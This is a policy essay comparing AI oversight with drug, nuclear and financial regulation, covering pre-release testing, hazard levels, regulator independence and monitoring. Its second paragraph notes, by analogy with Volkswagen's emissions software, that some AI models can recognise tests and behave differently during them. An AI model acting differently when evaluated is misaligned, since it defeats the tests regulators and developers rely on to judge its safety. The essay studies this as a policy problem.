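Drug trials measure agreed outcomes, such as how many patients are alive after five years. There is no comparable agreed measure of whether an AI model will stay under control. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) says frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which Google's charitable arm funded, draws lessons from industries such as nanotechnology, including the need to settle definitions and measurements early.

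Developers can test software millions of times without endangering anyone, which is a big advantage. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If a model passed three million tests, its developer could be equally confident that it fails less than about once in a million uses. But that estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Some AI models can also recognise tests, and they may learn to behave differently during them without anyone intending it.

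Drug approval gets companies to produce evidence because they normally earn nothing from a drug until they can sell it. An AI developer, by contrast, benefits from a model as soon as its own staff can use it to write code or design the next one. Refusing permission to sell the model would still hurt the developer, but it would come after much of the benefit and some of the danger. Lorica (2026) is wary of new rules, but in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* he considers it practical in principle to require tests before a developer uses a model to build its successor. He asks who would set the criteria. The FDA's control over drug trials is a partial precedent for such a requirement.

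Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, removes the point at which regulators could control it. Inspectors recovered most of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Approval before release is therefore more valuable for these models, but it is also harder to enforce, because a developer in another country can publish a similar one. But a company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it faster than any drug company could empty pharmacy shelves. Approval suits these hosted models best, provided it also covers use inside the company.

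### Borrowing from banks and nuclear plants instead

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Hazard levels partly avoid the problem of undefined uses, because they depend on what a model could do. But the agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is optimistic because researchers still disagree about how to measure the dangers.

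*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) predicted that the industry and the Trump administration would favour something like FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. An AI version would need a public regulator behind it, as INPO does. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Worrying about White House control is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but auditors can't stop a release unless someone gives them the authority.

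### The Ada Lovelace Institute on growth duties

*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, examines how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. Smakman, Davies and their colleagues interviewed 28 experts. The report recommends well-funded regulators that are independent of both companies and ministers, with other public bodies to check their work. It also recommends that regulators or independent experts decide how safety is measured, so that companies don't "mark their own homework", and that people who suffer harm have somewhere to complain.

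Smakman and Davies's most distinctive warning is that duties to promote growth can weaken safety without much public benefit. A 2021 law required Britain's medicines regulator to consider how attractive the country was to the industry, and in 2023 the country's main financial regulators had to start promoting international competitiveness. Smakman and Davies note that about two-thirds of drugs approved through faster routes did no better than existing treatments, and that these drugs had more safety problems. This is weak evidence against growth duties, because faster routes existed long before those duties and also help patients who can't wait. The early Atomic Energy Commission is a better example of the danger. The agriculture ministry is a counterexample, because the BSE inquiry cleared it of favouring farmers. Growth duties therefore put oversight at risk but don't guarantee that it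 will fail.

They also argue against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. They say regulators often produce that evidence, so governments should first create bodies that can monitor harm and then adjust those bodies' powers. This is a strong argument for inspections and compulsory reports, which are easy to change, but a weaker one for early bans.

Monitoring still needs staff and enforcement. Companies were late with, or never finished, 47% of the follow-up work that European regulators required on cancer drugs. In Britain, about 90% of harmful reactions to medicines go unreported. AI companies can record how people use their hosted models, which could make monitoring easier, but a regulator would need the right to see those records.

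### How far a comparison can go

A comparison can show that a policy is possible and explain why it worked, but it cannot show how likely the policy is to work again. There was only one Baruch Plan and one early internet, and their outcomes depended partly on the politics of the time. The choice of case also tends to determine the conclusion. Someone who starts with thalidomide will probably favour approval before sale, while someone who starts with the internet will probably favour light rules.

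A better way to compare AI with an earlier technology is to identify what caused the earlier result and check whether the same cause applies to AI. Drug approval works because of a profit motive that AI developers only partly share. The scientists at Asilomar were few and agreed about the risk. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete for enormous profits and disagree about how dangerous their products are.

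Some features of AI make early oversight easier than it was for food or medicines. Regulators have few companies to inspect, and those companies depend on expensive chips and large data centres that are hard to hide. Many of the companies' researchers have warned about the dangers, and regulators can test a hosted model repeatedly before anyone uses it.

Other features of AI make oversight harder. AI companies were already rich before most governments had written any rules for them, whereas the American nuclear regulator began with no private reactor industry to resist it. Anyone who steals a model can copy it at almost no cost. New models appear within months of earlier ones, and each government fears that strict rules will help its rivals.

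The advantages could also fade. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights could outperform the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If that trend continues, more developers will be able to build dangerous models with less equipment. A regulator that starts later will then have more companies to watch and will be less able to find them by looking for large data centres.
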